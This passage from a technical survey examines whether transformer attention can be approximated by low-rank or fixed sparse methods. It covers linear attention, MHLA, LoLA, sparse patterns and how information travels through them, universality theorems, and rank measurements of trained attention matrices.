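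Real heads have more dimensions than a circle. If 1,000 keys point in random directions in 128 dimensions, most pairs are nearly perpendicular, so a scale of about 12 is enough to put 99% of a query's weight on the matching key. Linear attention with 128 features would leave 87.2% of the squared error on the same block. The near-perpendicularity of random directions is also why, in Likhosherstov and colleagues' theorem, the width a head needs grows only with the logarithm of n.

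### A different bottleneck, in the scoring

Some papers use "low-rank attention" to describe a head's scoring map rather than the attention matrix. A head computes the score of two token vectors x and y as xᵀW_Q W_Kᵀy, where W_Q and W_K are its learned query and key matrices. The scoring map is the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. Its rank is at most d, often 64 or 128, while the token vectors have D components, and D can be in the thousands. If two tokens differ only in directions that the map sends to zero, the head gives them the same scores. This limit doesn't depend on the length of the text, and a head with a low-rank scoring map can still produce a full-rank attention matrix, as the circle shows.

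Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (*On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, 2024) studied this bottleneck with a nearest-neighbour task. The layer receives several points on a sphere in D dimensions, plus one more point, and must output whichever of the first points is closest to the last. One head with a full-rank scoring map can do this for any number of points if the map is a large multiple of the identity, because the closest point then gets the highest score.

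Adding more narrow heads can't easily make up for this. Amsel and colleagues proved that even with two candidate points, the number of narrow heads in one layer must grow exponentially with D − d to keep the error small. For D = 64 and d = 8, their bound is about 268 million heads, times an unspecified constant. With a second layer, a number of rank-1 heads proportional to D³ is enough to choose between two candidates by voting. Amsel and colleagues conjecture that no fixed network of narrow heads works for every number of points.

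In their experiments, standard transformers with D = 64 had to find the farthest point instead of the nearest, in sets of 16 points. With one layer, only full-width heads learned the task accurately, and even 128 heads of width 32 failed. Adding layers narrowed the gap between narrower and full-width heads but did not close it.

Kuang, Amsel and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices*, found the same limit in a regression task. The prompt lists input vectors with their outputs under an unknown linear rule, and the model must apply the rule to a new input. Six-layer transformers with eight heads failed unless the head width nearly matched the dimension of the inputs. With a full-rank structured matrix as the scoring map, the eight-head model learned the task at D = 256, whereas ordinary eight-head attention still failed at D =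 512. The structured matrix has about D^1.5 parameters, compared with D² for a dense one.

Kuang and colleagues add that language modelling doesn't seem to suffer from this bottleneck. In their own test on text, they used fewer query and key components to score distant pairs of characters. Every pair used at least 32 of the 64 components, and closer pairs used progressively more, which cut the multiplications for the score matrix by 40%. For the same computation, these models reached a lower loss than models with ordinary attention. However, the texts were only 1,024 characters long, and the method still scores every pair.

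### Raising the rank

Zhang and colleagues measured the first kind of cap in DeiT-T, a small image classifier. As the number of tokens grew, the rank of linear attention never rose above the head width, which was at most 72. Averaged over 500 samples, its weights were also much more evenly spread than softmax's.

Their fix, multi-head linear attention (MHLA), splits the tokens into M blocks and keeps a separate summary H for each. Each block of queries uses its own mixture of the M summaries, with learned weights. The rows of the attention matrix for one query block have rank at most d, so the whole matrix can have rank up to M × d, or n if that is smaller. With 1,024 tokens, 16 blocks and d = 64, the bound is the full 1,024.

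| Test | Softmax | Linear attention | MHLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy, DeiT-T (%) | 72.2 | 69.8 | 75.8 |
| ImageNet accuracy, DeiT-S (%) | 79.8 | 77.6 | 81.0 |
| Video generation, total VBench score | 83.31 | 58.24 | 82.62 |
| Seconds to generate a video | 166 | 82 | 81 |

Only the video test used long inputs. Zhang and colleagues replaced the attention in every layer of Wan2.1-1.3B, a trained video generator, and trained it further on clips of 31,500 tokens. On the part of the score that measures how well the video matches the prompt, plain linear attention scored 11.38, against 75.65 for softmax. MHLA scored 76.16 and ran as fast as linear attention.

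These results show that low-rank attention can be much better than its simplest form, but the higher rank may not be the reason. When Zhang and colleagues froze the mixing weights at their starting values, which favour nearby blocks, DeiT-T still reached 75.1%. Most of the gain on images could therefore come from favouring nearby blocks.

The higher rank of MHLA's attention matrix also helps little with lookup, because it doesn't increase the number of keys that one query can choose between. Suppose the 1,000 pairs stay fixed while the query at one position runs through all 1,000 possible requests. Its block's mixing weights are the same for every request, so the 1,000 rows of attention weights it could produce form a table of rank at most d.

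The language results fit this. Zhang and colleagues trained models of about 340 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can use a passage to predict its last word, MHLA did worse, with a perplexity of 71.64 against the softmax transformer's 60.46. MHLA scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, by 23.7% to 22.9%, but both scores are below the 25% expected from random guessing among its four options.

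### Keeping the pairs that the state garbles

McDermott, Heath and Parhi (2025), in *LoLA*, keep the rank unchanged and add a small exact memory. They first calculated the minimum error of linear attention in approximating softmax. They drew random vectors, computed e^(x·y) for every pair, and applied the Eckart–Young theorem to the resulting matrix. Its singular values fell slowly, and the minimum error grew with both the number of vectors and their dimension. Linear attention usually has about twice as many features as a head has dimensions, or 256 features for Llama-3.1-8B.

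Their starting point was LoLCATs, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that uses exact attention for the last 64 tokens and linear attention for everything older. LoLA adds a third store, and handles each key–value pair as follows:

1. A new pair enters the sliding window, where queries read it exactly.
2. When it leaves the window, the program queries the linear state with the pair's own key and measures how far the answer is from the pair's value. McDermott and colleagues call the distance the self-recall error.
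3. The program does the same for every pair in a small cache, and keeps the pairs with the largest errors there in exact form.
4. The pairs with smaller errors go into the linear state for good.

LoLA uses the trained LoLCATs weights without further training. The table gives the share of seven-digit numbers that each model retrieved from among random sentences.

| Model | Window | Exact cache | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
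|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | everything | – | 100% | 100% |
| LoLCATs | 64 | – | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| LoLCATs | 512 | – | 24.6% | 8.8% |
| LoLA | 256 | 256 | 99.6% | 97.4% |

LoLCATs retrieved the number about as often as it fell within the window, so the linear state added almost nothing. But the state did help LoLA, which scored 100% at 2,000 tokens with a window and a cache of 512 pairs each. LoLA's score fell to 14% when McDermott and colleagues hid the state from the queries, and to 26% when they hid the cache.

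The choice of pairs also matters, and minimizing squared error doesn't pick the best ones. In a test with 512 tokens, keeping the pairs with the largest self-recall error gave 99.0%. Keeping the pairs whose softmax weights linear attention approximated worst gave 11.4%, less than the 29.4% from a wider window with no cache. A method can therefore bring the attention matrix closer to softmax's and still retrieve less.

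LoLA's cache depends on the text, but its size is fixed, and the program fills it before reading the question. These limits show on harder tests. With 512 pairs in each store, retrieval was 92.2% at 8,000 tokens and 13.6% at 16,000. LoLCATs had trained only on texts of 1,024 tokens, which may account for part of that drop. Over ten harder tasks at 4,000 tokens, including tracking variables and finding several keys at once, LoLA averaged 45.2%, Llama averaged 91.7%, and LoLCATs with a cache of the same total size as LoLA's averaged 6.7%.

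### Heads that leave their rank unused

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs*, measured how much of the state's possible rank a trained model uses. They studied Qwen3-Next, an open hybrid model with softmax attention in some of its 48 layers and a gated form of DeltaNet in the others. Each token adds a matrix of rank 1 to a head's 128×128 state, so after t tokens the state has rank at most t, and never more than 128. Sun and colleagues measured the rank by counting the singular values larger than a ten-thousandth of the largest one.

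In about half the heads, the rank climbed to the cap and stayed there, and in the rest it stayed near zero. Each head was in the same group on ordinary prose, code and mathematical papers, so the split seems to come from training rather than from the text.

Sun and colleagues then removed each group in turn and tested the model on finding a sentence in a long text (the needle test) and on mathematics problems.

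| Model and test | Intact | Without high-rank heads | Without low-rank heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, needle test | 93.8% | 90.6% | 46.9% |
| Instruct, MATH-500 | 75.0% | 68.8% | 25.0% |
| Thinking, needle test | 90.6% | 62.5% | 43.8% |
| Thinking, MATH-500 | 78.1% | 65.6% | 25.0% |

They conclude that the high-rank heads are largely redundant, perhaps because these heads store every token indiscriminately until the pairs interfere. The Instruct version supports this better than the Thinking version, which lost almost a third of its needle score without the high-rank heads. All the scores are multiples of 1/32, which suggests 32 questions per test, so the drop from 93.8% to 90.6% would amount to one question. The damage from removing the low-rank heads is too large to be noise.

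The rank of a head's state is evidently a poor guide to how much the head contributes. The needle test requires storing only one fact, so a state with a few clean directions can pass it with a rank well below the cap. Looking up 1,000 facts in a text would test the state harder, although in a hybrid model the softmax layers could retrieve them instead.

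## Fixed sparse patterns and how far information travels through them

A fixed sparse pattern computes exact attention weights for a few pairs of tokens, chosen by position, so it avoids the blurring of low-rank methods. If the pattern doesn't pair a passkey with the answer, information about the passkey can reach the answer only through intermediate tokens, over several layers.

A sparse pattern can be treated as a graph in which each token is a point and an arrow runs from token j to token i if i may attend to j. Information can travel along one arrow, or hop, per layer. It can also stay at a token, because each layer adds its output to its input (a residual connection).

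### Patterns and their hops

In a causal sliding window of width W, each token attends to itself and the W − 1 tokens before it. Each layer carries information forward by at most W − 1 positions, so L layers carry it at most L(W − 1) positions, as *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) explains. With a window of 4,096 tokens, crossing a million tokens takes 245 layers. MiniMax-M2.7's 62 layers would cover 253,890 tokens with the same window.

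If a token attends only to every 16th token in a dilated window, the same 4,096 entries cover 16 times the distance, but other heads without gaps must cover the tokens in between. *Longformer* (Beltagy, Peters and Cohan, 2020) tested this on a character-level language model. Dilating two heads in the upper layers lowered the loss from 1.21 to 1.20 bits per character. Widening the window from 32 at the bottom layer to 512 at the top gave 1.21, compared with 1.23 for a constant window of the same average width.

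Child, Gray and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers*, designed two patterns that link any two tokens in two hops. In the strided pattern, one head attends to the previous l tokens and another to every l-th token, counting back from the current one. Setting l to about √n, or 1,000 for a million tokens, minimizes computation. If the passkey is at position 123,456 and the question at 900,000, the token at 124,000 copies the passkey through its local head. In the next layer, the question can attend to that token through its strided head because the token is exactly 776 strides back.

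The second pattern, which Child and colleagues call fixed, divides the text into blocks of l tokens. One head attends within the current block, and the other attends to the last c tokens of every earlier block, which act as a summary of that block.

A global token attends to every token, and every token attends to it, so any two tokens are at most two hops apart. *Big Bird* (Zaheer, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020) combines g global tokens with a window of w neighbours and r random links per token. The random links also shorten paths quickly. With 100 per token, three hops can reach up to 100³, or a million, tokens.

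A fourth family spaces its links by powers of two. Tan and colleagues give PowerAttention as an example. If each token attends to the tokens 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on positions back, the fewest hops needed to connect two tokens equals the number of 1s in the distance between them written in binary.

| Pattern | Entries in the last row at 1,000,000 tokens | Most hops between two tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window, W = 4,096 | 4,096 | 245 |
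| Dilated window, gap of 16, plus a head without gaps | 8,192 | 17 |
| Powers of two | about 20 | 19 |
| Strided, l = 1,000 | about 2,000 | 2 |
| Fixed, l = 1,000 and c = 32 | about 33,000 | 2 |
| Window of 4,096 plus one global token, no causal mask | 4,097 | 2 |

Patterns with the same hop count can perform very differently. Child and colleagues trained models on Wikipedia text, byte by byte, with a context of 12,288 bytes. The fixed pattern did best, at 0.99 bits per byte, against 1.00 for full attention and 1.13 for the strided pattern. On small images the strided pattern did best, at 2.80 against 2.82 for full attention. Child and colleagues explain that strides suit data with a regular structure. Images have this structure because the pixel above is always the same distance back in the sequence, but text does not.

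The fixed pattern succeeded on text, but it also took more computation than √n suggests. With l = 128 and c = 32, the last row keeps about 3,170 of its 12,288 entries, or about a quarter. Two strided heads with l = 128 would keep about 220.

### What survives the hops

A hop count gives the farthest distance information could travel but doesn't measure how much of it arrives. *LT2* (2026) estimates how much is lost with a simple model in which each token, at every layer, keeps a share α of its own vector and takes the rest from the average of its window. The paper puts α between 0.9 and 0.99 in trained networks. Each hop multiplies a distant token's influence by 1 − α, so almost nothing should arrive from beyond two or three windows, however many layers the model has. *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far*, from MIT HAN Lab, also concludes that the effective reach is about one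 window regardless of depth.

The claim about depth is too strong for this model, because a signal can make its hops in any of the layers. With α = 0.95 and 62 layers, it makes 3.1 hops on average. For a window of 4,096 tokens, the average contribution comes from about 6,300 tokens back. Anything more than 36,855 tokens back needs at least ten hops, and less than 0.1% of the signal makes that many. Depth helps, but the effective reach is far below the 253,890 tokens that the hop count allows.

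The model also assumes that every token averages its whole window. A trained head can put nearly all its weight on one token, and a passkey copied that way would fade much less. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) cites work by Cabannes and colleagues in which sliding windows improved long-term memorization, apparently because they led the network to learn to pass information beyond one window. How much information windows relay therefore depends on training.

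Even a short path between distant tokens doesn't guarantee full quality. The language model in *InfiX-V1* (2026) starts with a full-attention layer and has another after every three window layers, so the input to every window layer can already contain information from the whole text. Swapping in the window layers with no other change still made the model worse. Giving those layers more and wider heads largely fixed this, which suggests that they had lacked capacity.

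### Global tokens and the causal mask

Global tokens work well in models that read the whole text at once. For question answering, Beltagy and colleagues made every question token global, so the question could attend directly to the entire document. They tested this on WikiHop, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. The full design scored 73.8%. The score fell to 72.2% without separate query, key and value matrices for the global tokens, and to 65.5% without global attention as well. Global attention therefore added 6.7 points on texts of up to 4,096 tokens.

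The causal mask removes most of this benefit. In the causal form that Tan and colleagues describe, a global token attends only to earlier tokens, and only later tokens attend to it, so it can carry information only from the text before it to the text after it. A global token at the start has no earlier text to draw on, one at the end has no later tokens to pass information to, and one at position 500,000 of a million-token text holds no information from the second half.

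Designers have mostly worked around the problem. For left-to-right prediction, Beltagy and colleagues used only plain and dilated windows. Zaheer and colleagues used their pattern to read documents and kept full attention for writing summaries, whose median length is about 200 tokens. Ren, Dai and colleagues (2021) also say in *Combiner* that global attention is hard to apply to left-to-right models.

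Many causal models with sliding windows let every token attend to the first few tokens of the text, called attention sinks. Trained models put large weights on these tokens even when their meaning is irrelevant, and *Sliding-window beats linear attention* describes a collapse in performance when the window moves past them. Attending to the sinks keeps the attention weights in their usual range, but the sinks can't hold information about later text.

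A causal model could instead have a new global token every 1,000 tokens. This would restore short paths with modest extra computation, since only 1,000 rows of a million would be full. But global tokens before the question could not attend to it, so they could not use it to select information from the document. In a bidirectional model, a global token can attend to the question in one layer, use it to search the document in the next, and pass the result back in a third.

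The question's tokens can still attend to every earlier token, because everything they need comes before them. QASparse does this, so its sparse pattern applies only to the text before the question.

### What the universality theorems prove

Supporters of fixed patterns can point to two theorems from 2020, which say that sparse attention loses nothing in principle. The one in *O(n) Connections are Expressive Enough* sets three conditions on a pattern:

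1. Every token attends to itself.
2. Some chain of direct links runs through all the tokens.
3. After a finite number of layers, information from every token can reach every other token.

If these conditions hold, sparse transformers can approximate any continuous function. Two heads of width 1 per layer are enough, but the theorem sets no limit on the number of layers. A sliding window that covers tokens on both sides meets the conditions, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer better-connected patterns. It applies to models that read the whole text at once, and it assumes a fixed text length.

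The theorem by Zaheer and colleagues covers any pattern that contains a global token. Its proof runs as follows:

1. Round every number in the input to a multiple of a small step δ, so that only finitely many texts are possible.
2. Go through the tokens one at a time. Token i combines its own number with the global token's, which gives a code for the first i tokens. The global token then takes in this code. After n rounds it holds a single number that identifies the whole text.
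3. Use feed-forward layers to look up the right output for each code. This takes a number of layers proportional to n/δ^(dn), where d is here the number of components per token.

A text of 100 tokens, each with one component that is either 0 or ½ (so δ = ½ and d = 1), contains 100 bits of information. The global token's number grows to roughly 2^10,000, which has about 3,000 digits and exceeds the 64-bit floating-point maximum of about 2^1,024. The lookup takes on the order of 100 × 2^100 layers, or about 10^32.

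The corresponding proof for full attention needs the same number of lookup layers. Both proofs in effect build a network that memorizes one answer for every possible text. They show that sparse attention can match full attention, but only at a depth where a direct link between two tokens no longer matters. The theorems therefore don't show whether a 62-layer model can find a passkey.

*On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) summarizes a result that sparse attention can simulate a layer of full attention with a fixed number of extra layers. For long texts, this can hold in general only if the vectors get wider as the text grows, because Zaheer and colleagues also give a matching task that, under a standard conjecture, takes sparse attention far more layers.

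Zaheer and colleagues also prove that a model with a sparse causal pattern can carry out any computation, given exact numbers and enough steps. Their proof shows how much extra work lookup takes under such a pattern. At each step, the simulated machine must find what it last wrote at some place in its memory. Full attention finds this in one step. The sparse model instead writes about one extra token for each earlier step of the machine. Each extra token checks one earlier step and passes on the best match so far. Simulating 1,000 steps this way takes about 500,000 tokens. The search works because it starts after the model has computed which place in memory to look up.

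### Copying through a relay

*O(n) Connections are Expressive Enough* also tests how well small models copy a string of 127 random symbols. Each token could attend to 10% to 13% of the 256 positions. The table shows the share of symbols the models copied correctly.

| Attention layers | Strided | One global token plus neighbours | Random links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 100% | 29.7% | 63.4% |
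| 3 | 100% | 42.2% | 70.3% |
| 4 | 100% | 83.6% | 95.5% |

The strided pattern and the global token both connect any two tokens in two hops. A two-layer model with the strided pattern copied strings perfectly, while a four-layer model with the global token still made errors. Under the strided pattern, different symbols can travel through different relay tokens, but with the global token, nearly the whole string has to fit into one vector.

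The ranking was different on ordinary next-word prediction, where the global-token and strided patterns were among the best. So a pattern can again score well on average and still be poor at lookup.

### Relaying before the question is known

Copying is a favourable case for relays because it is clear in advance that every symbol will be needed. Most questions about a long text require only a few details, and it isn't clear which ones until the question comes.

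Suppose a detective novel mentions at token 100,400 that Mira hid a key in a blue tin. At token 500,700 someone takes the blue tin to the boathouse, and at token 900,000 the user asks where Mira's key is. A window covering the 4,096 tokens before the question contains neither clue.

With full attention, the last token can attend to the first clue, about Mira's key. Its vector then contains "blue tin", and a later layer can use that information to attend to the second clue, about the tin.

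With strides of 1,000, the first clue can reach the question through token 101,000, and the second through token 501,000. Token 101,000 can attend to the thousand tokens before it, which may mention dozens of objects and places. Neither the question nor the boathouse has come up yet, so nothing marks the tin as important. If token 101,000's vector leaves out the tin, the question can't recover it from there. The first clue can also reach token 899,400 through a strided head, and the question can then read it from that token through a local head. But token 899,400 also comes before the question, unless the question is more than 600 tokens long.

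A relay token can also hold only a limited amount of data. In each layer, MiniMax-M2.7 stores 4,096 bytes of keys and values per token, and a thousand tokens of English is about 4,000 bytes of plain text. A strided relay could therefore hold its thousand tokens only if it used almost every bit to store them. A single global token for a million tokens would have to hold about a thousand times more than it can.

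Experiments by Child and colleagues suggest that trained relays hold much less than this. They found that using one relay token per block (c = 1) limited the network significantly. Their best text model used 32 of every 128 tokens as relays.

A model that writes a long answer can reach earlier tokens without relays, because the local and strided links of 1,000 consecutive tokens together cover every earlier position. If the model reasons about the question at length, some token will therefore attend directly to each clue. But position alone determines which token that is, and that token may be part of an unrelated step. Methods that choose what to attend to after seeing the query don't depend on this coincidence.

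Ren and colleagues measured how much fixed patterns hurt performance when models have many hops available. They trained two groups of 12-layer models on texts of 2,048 tokens, varying only the attention within each group. One group predicted the next word in Wikipedia articles. The other filled in hidden words in web pages and could attend to tokens in both directions. The row-and-column pattern resembles strided attention. It arranges the text in a grid, and each token attends to its own row and column.

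| Attention | Next word (perplexity) | Hidden words (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 17.26 | 4.55 |
| Fixed pattern | 18.04 | 5.28 |
| Row and column | 20.82 | 5.37 |
| Window, global and random links | – | 4.70 |
| Combiner, fixed pattern | 17.70 | 5.17 |
| Combiner, row and column | 17.56 | 4.81 |

The models had six times as many layers as the two hops require, yet every fixed pattern did worse than full attention. Among the purely sparse patterns, the one with global tokens came closest to full attention. Ren and colleagues suspect this is because all tokens can attend to a global token, which is possible only without a causal mask.

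Their own method, Combiner, fills in the missing entries. Each token attends directly to some tokens and to a summary of each remaining group. The weights within a group are computed from the group itself and are the same for every later token, so, as in Linformer, a query can't pick out one token from the group. Combiner closed much of the gap on Wikipedia, even though the summaries must still be computed before the query.

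The benefit of a longer context can outweigh these losses. With 8,192 tokens of context, Combiner reached a perplexity of 16.49 on Wikipedia, better than the 17.26 that full attention reached with 2,048 tokens. Full attention ran out of memory at 8,192 tokens on the hardware Ren and colleagues used.

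## Whether attention matrices in trained models are low-rank or sparse

Fixed approximations would lose little if trained models produced attention matrices that were nearly low-rank, or sparse in the same places, for every text, but Premise 1 is that they do not. Researchers have measured these matrices since 2020, and their results can look contradictory. For example, Li and Yao (2026), in *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry*, computed two kinds of rank for the same GPT-2 attention matrices on 1,024-token texts and found medians of 1.18 and 314.

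### Ways to count rank

All the common measures are computed from the matrix's singular values. The sum of their squares equals the sum of the matrix's squared entries, often called its energy. The examples below use a matrix with singular values 2, 1 and 1.

- **Numerical rank** counts the singular values above a small threshold. Here it is 3.
- **Energy captured** is the share of the energy in the r largest singular values. Here the largest one holds 4/6, or 67%. Many papers report how many are needed to reach 90%, which here is all 3.
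- **Stable rank** is the total energy divided by the largest squared singular value, here 6/4 = 1.5.
- **Entropy effective rank** divides each singular value by their sum to get shares p, and then computes e^(−Σ p ln p). With shares ½, ¼ and ¼ this gives 2.83. A matrix with k equal singular values scores exactly k.

The measures can differ greatly on long texts, as they do for three example heads that each process 1,024 tokens. The averaging head and the copying head have larger versions of the two 4×4 matrices used earlier to introduce rank and sparsity. In the mixed head, every token puts 0.7 of its attention weight on the first token and 0.3 on itself.

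| Measure | Averaging head | Copying head | Mixed head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical rank | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Singular values needed for 90% of the energy | 1 | 922 | 363 |
| Stable rank | 1 | 1,024 | 1.18 |
| Entropy effective rank | 1 | 1,024 | 818 |

The mixed head has the same stable rank as the median GPT-2 head. Its weight on the first token produces one very large singular value, about 22.4, while nearly all the others are 0.3. A rank-1 approximation captures 85% of the energy, but it gives every token nearly the same output and loses what each token copied from itself. A low stable rank therefore doesn't show that everything outside the dominant direction can be discarded.

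Attention sinks probably explain GPT-2's low stable rank of 1.18. If its heads averaged all earlier tokens equally under the causal mask, their stable rank would be at least 1.9, because Li and Yao show that the largest singular value of that averaging matrix is at most 2. A stable rank of 1.18 requires many rows to put much of their weight on the same few columns. Serret and colleagues plotted such columns in some heads of Llama 3.2 1B.

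*The Entropic Bound for Transformers* (Yoon, 2026) gives another reason not to read much into these numbers. The effective rank of attention hardly changed across language models trained on texts of very different complexity. Yoon suggests that attention patterns common to all texts, such as attending to nearby tokens and to sinks, dominate the measurement.

### What researchers measured

The studies also differ in which matrix they measured and how long the input was. The oldest, *Linformer* and *SMYRF* (2020), used the matrix after softmax, while Lee's *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) used the scores before softmax. *SLA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which studied a video generator, had the longest input.

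| Source | Model | Tokens | Matrix | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Linformer* | RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large, all layers | 512 | Attention matrix | A few singular values dominate, more so in higher layers |
| *SMYRF* | BERT; BigGAN, an image generator | 64 and 256; 4,096 × 1,024 | Attention matrix | Singular values fall off quickly, exponentially in BigGAN |
| Serret and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | 309 | Exponentiated scores, then the attention matrix | Strong decay, then weaker decay |
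| Lee | Five language models, 124 million to 7 billion parameters | 256 | Score matrix | 2 to 11 singular values hold 90% of the energy |
| Li and Yao | GPT-2, all layers | 1,024 | Attention matrix | Median stable rank 1.18, entropy effective rank 314 |
| Jintao Zhang and colleagues | Wan2.1, a video generator | About 30,000 | Largest 8% of weights, then the other 92% | High stable rank, then very low |

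None of the text measurements in the table goes beyond 1,024 tokens, but a fixed rank works for longer texts only if the required rank does not grow with length. *Linformer* reports how much of the sum of singular values lies in the largest 128 out of 512. If the approximation always required a quarter of the singular values, a rank of 128 would be enough at 512 tokens, but 128,000 tokens would require a rank of 32,000.

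*Linformer* also offers a proof that attention is low-rank. The theorem is that for any column w of the value matrix, some matrix with rank proportional to log n gives nearly the same output as the attention matrix A. This is a weak result, because for a single column the rank-1 matrix (Aw)wᵀ/|w|² gives exactly Aw. The proof builds its matrix without using w, by randomly projecting the n tokens onto 5 ln(n)/(ε² − ε³) dimensions for a target relative error of ε. This construction fails for sharp attention. For the copying head at 512 tokens and ε = ½, the projection keeps 250 dimensions, and the typical error is 1.4 times as large as the output.

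Serret and colleagues' comparison shows how much the choice of matrix matters. Suppose the exponentiated scores of two tokens are (1,000, 0) and (0, 1), with tiny entries rounded to zero. The first row holds 99.9999% of the energy (the sum of squared entries), so the matrix is close to rank 1. Softmax divides each row by its total, which gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the two rows then have equal energy. A method that approximates the exponentiated scores well can therefore approximate the attention weights badly in every row with a small total.

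### Low-rank scores and the error after softmax

Lee's figure of 2 to 11 describes the scores before softmax, so it isn't direct evidence that attention matrices are low-rank. Lee subtracted each row's mean from the score matrix, which doesn't change the result of softmax, and computed singular values for every head on five books. Reaching 90% of the energy took 2 singular values in GPT-2, 8 in Llama-3.2-1B, and 10 or 11 in the three models with 128-component keys. As the circle example showed, scores of rank 2 can still produce an attention matrix of full rank. Low-rank scores therefore mean that a model could use shorter queries and keys, but not that it could use a small summary of the text.

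Even for the scores, an approximation that keeps 90% of the energy is less accurate than it sounds. Lee kept only the largest r components, applied softmax, and summed the absolute differences from the original attention weights in each row. Half of that sum is the share of the row's weight that ends up on the wrong tokens.

| Components kept | Misplaced weight, average row | Misplaced weight, worst row |
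|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16–23% | 45–66% |
| 20 | 9–15% | 26–42% |
| 40 | 3–7% | 8–20% |

The ranges cover the five models. The worst rows matter because a lookup may depend on a single row. Lee leaves open how these errors affect the model's predictions, and whether they accumulate or cancel over many layers.

Lee also asked whether the low rank comes from the model's weights or from the text. The learned scoring map W_Q W_Kᵀ needed 38 to 75 components to capture 90% of its energy, so the weights alone don't restrict attention to a small set of directions. Lee concludes that no fixed projection can compress the keys, because the useful directions change with every text.

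That goes further than the measurements. Lee analysed each text separately, and a flat spectrum in the weights doesn't rule out that all texts use the same few directions. Serret and colleagues describe a method, Loki, whose developers found that the keys of several models need about 80 of 128 components to reach 90% of their variance. If those components describe many texts pooled together, the gap between 80 and 11 suggests that the directions do differ between texts. The comparison is loose, since the 80 is for keys and the 11 is for scores.

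### Large weights and the background

For video, Jintao Zhang and colleagues found that neither sparsity nor low rank describes the whole attention matrix. In their sample from Wan2.1, about 8.1% of the weights were larger than the average weight, 1/n, and about 45% were smaller than a hundredth of the average. Skipping the smallest 45% changed the layer's output by less than 3%, but keeping only the largest 8.1% changed it by about 33%. The many weights in between therefore matter together, though each matters little alone.

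They then split the matrix into the largest 8% of the weights, whose stable rank was comparable to that of the full matrix, and the remaining 92%, whose stable rank was very low. This suggests computing the few large weights exactly, since no low-rank matrix can match them, and using a low-rank method for the smooth remainder.

Their method, sparse-linear attention (SLA), does this as follows:

1. It averages the queries and keys within blocks and computes a small attention matrix between the averages.
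2. For each block of queries, it uses this matrix to sort the key blocks into critical, marginal and negligible ones, in preset proportions.
3. It computes exact attention for the critical blocks and linear attention for the marginal ones, and skips the rest.
4. It multiplies the linear part by a learned matrix and adds it to the exact part.

After fine-tuning, SLA cut the attention computation in Wan2.1-1.3B by 95% without reducing video quality. Attention ran 13.7 times faster and the whole generator 2.2 times faster. Linear attention alone does badly in this model, as the MHLA experiments showed.

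SLA's success still doesn't prove that the background has low rank. The evidence is a typical example measured by stable rank, which can be low even when a matrix needs many singular values. The mixed head above has a stable rank of 1.18 but needs 363 singular values for 90% of its energy. Jintao Zhang and colleagues describe their linear part as a learned compensation that makes the sparse part work better, not an approximation of the marginal weights' output, so the model needs fine-tuning.

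### Heads that retrieve and heads that don't

Attention heads can differ widely, which averages over all heads don't show. Li and Yao found that in a typical GPT-2 layer, the highest entropy effective rank among the heads was 6.6 times the lowest. This matters because different heads suit different approximations.

A previous-token head puts all of each token's weight on the token just before it. Like the matrix of the thousand lookups, its attention matrix has nearly full rank, so no rank-64 matrix comes close to it, but a sliding window two tokens wide reproduces it exactly for every text. A diffuse head spreads its weight evenly, so keeping 64 of the 1,000 entries in the last row covers only 6.4% of that row's weight, while linear attention with a single feature gives the exact average.

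Retrieval heads fit neither, because they put a large weight on a distant token whose position depends on the text. To find them, researchers hide an answer in a long irrelevant text and ask the model for it. A head's retrieval score is the share of answer tokens that the model writes while the head's largest weight is on the same token in the hidden passage.

According to *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024), 3% to 6% of attention heads have a retrieval score above 0.1, and 45% to 73% score zero. The proportions were similar across model sizes and families. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) notes that the score detects only literal copying and can miss heads that find a paraphrase or a relevant passage, so the true share of retrieval heads may be higher.

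*Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026) found that the average distance at which each head in Qwen2.5-7B attends followed much the same pattern across layers and heads for inputs of 4,000 to 100,000 tokens. Heads whose query and key weights had a low effective rank attended farther back, while those with a high one concentrated on recent tokens. Restricting the low-rank heads, a few at a time, to the first 128 tokens and the latest 256 quickly destroyed the model's ability to retrieve a passkey. Restricting the high-rank heads in the same way had little effect.

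Low-rank weights in a head were therefore associated with long-distance retrieval, the task that a low-rank attention matrix does worst. This is possible because a head with a low-rank scoring map can still produce a full-rank attention matrix.

Premise 1 looks false for most heads, but it seems true of a small group that long-distance lookup depends on. This agrees with Li, Tai and colleagues' finding that a model can still look things up when a quarter of its heads have fixed patterns. Most of the language models measured have 7 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest has about 70 billion, so these measurements are only indirect evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

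### Only the product with the values reaches the next layer

All these measurements treat the attention matrix A as the thing to preserve, but the next layer receives AV, the weighted averages of the values, rather than A itself. Many different matrices give the same AV.

One of them always has low rank. Let V⁺ be the pseudo-inverse of V. The matrix VV⁺ projects onto the columns of V, so it leaves V unchanged: VV⁺V = V. It follows that

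(AVV⁺)V = AV

The matrix AVV⁺ gives exactly the same output as A, and its rank is at most the rank of V, which is at most the number of components in a value vector. In MiniMax-M2.7 that number is 128, regardless of the text's length.

The example with "Ana" shows how this works. Its value matrix has the columns (10, 0, 0, 2) and (0, 10, 5, 0), so AVV⁺ has rank 2, while the masked attention matrix has rank 4. The row for "she" changes as follows:

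| | Ana | ran | home | she | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.610 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.225 | (6.55, 1.24) |
| AVV⁺ | 0.630 | 0.099 | 0.050 | 0.126 | (6.55, 1.24) |

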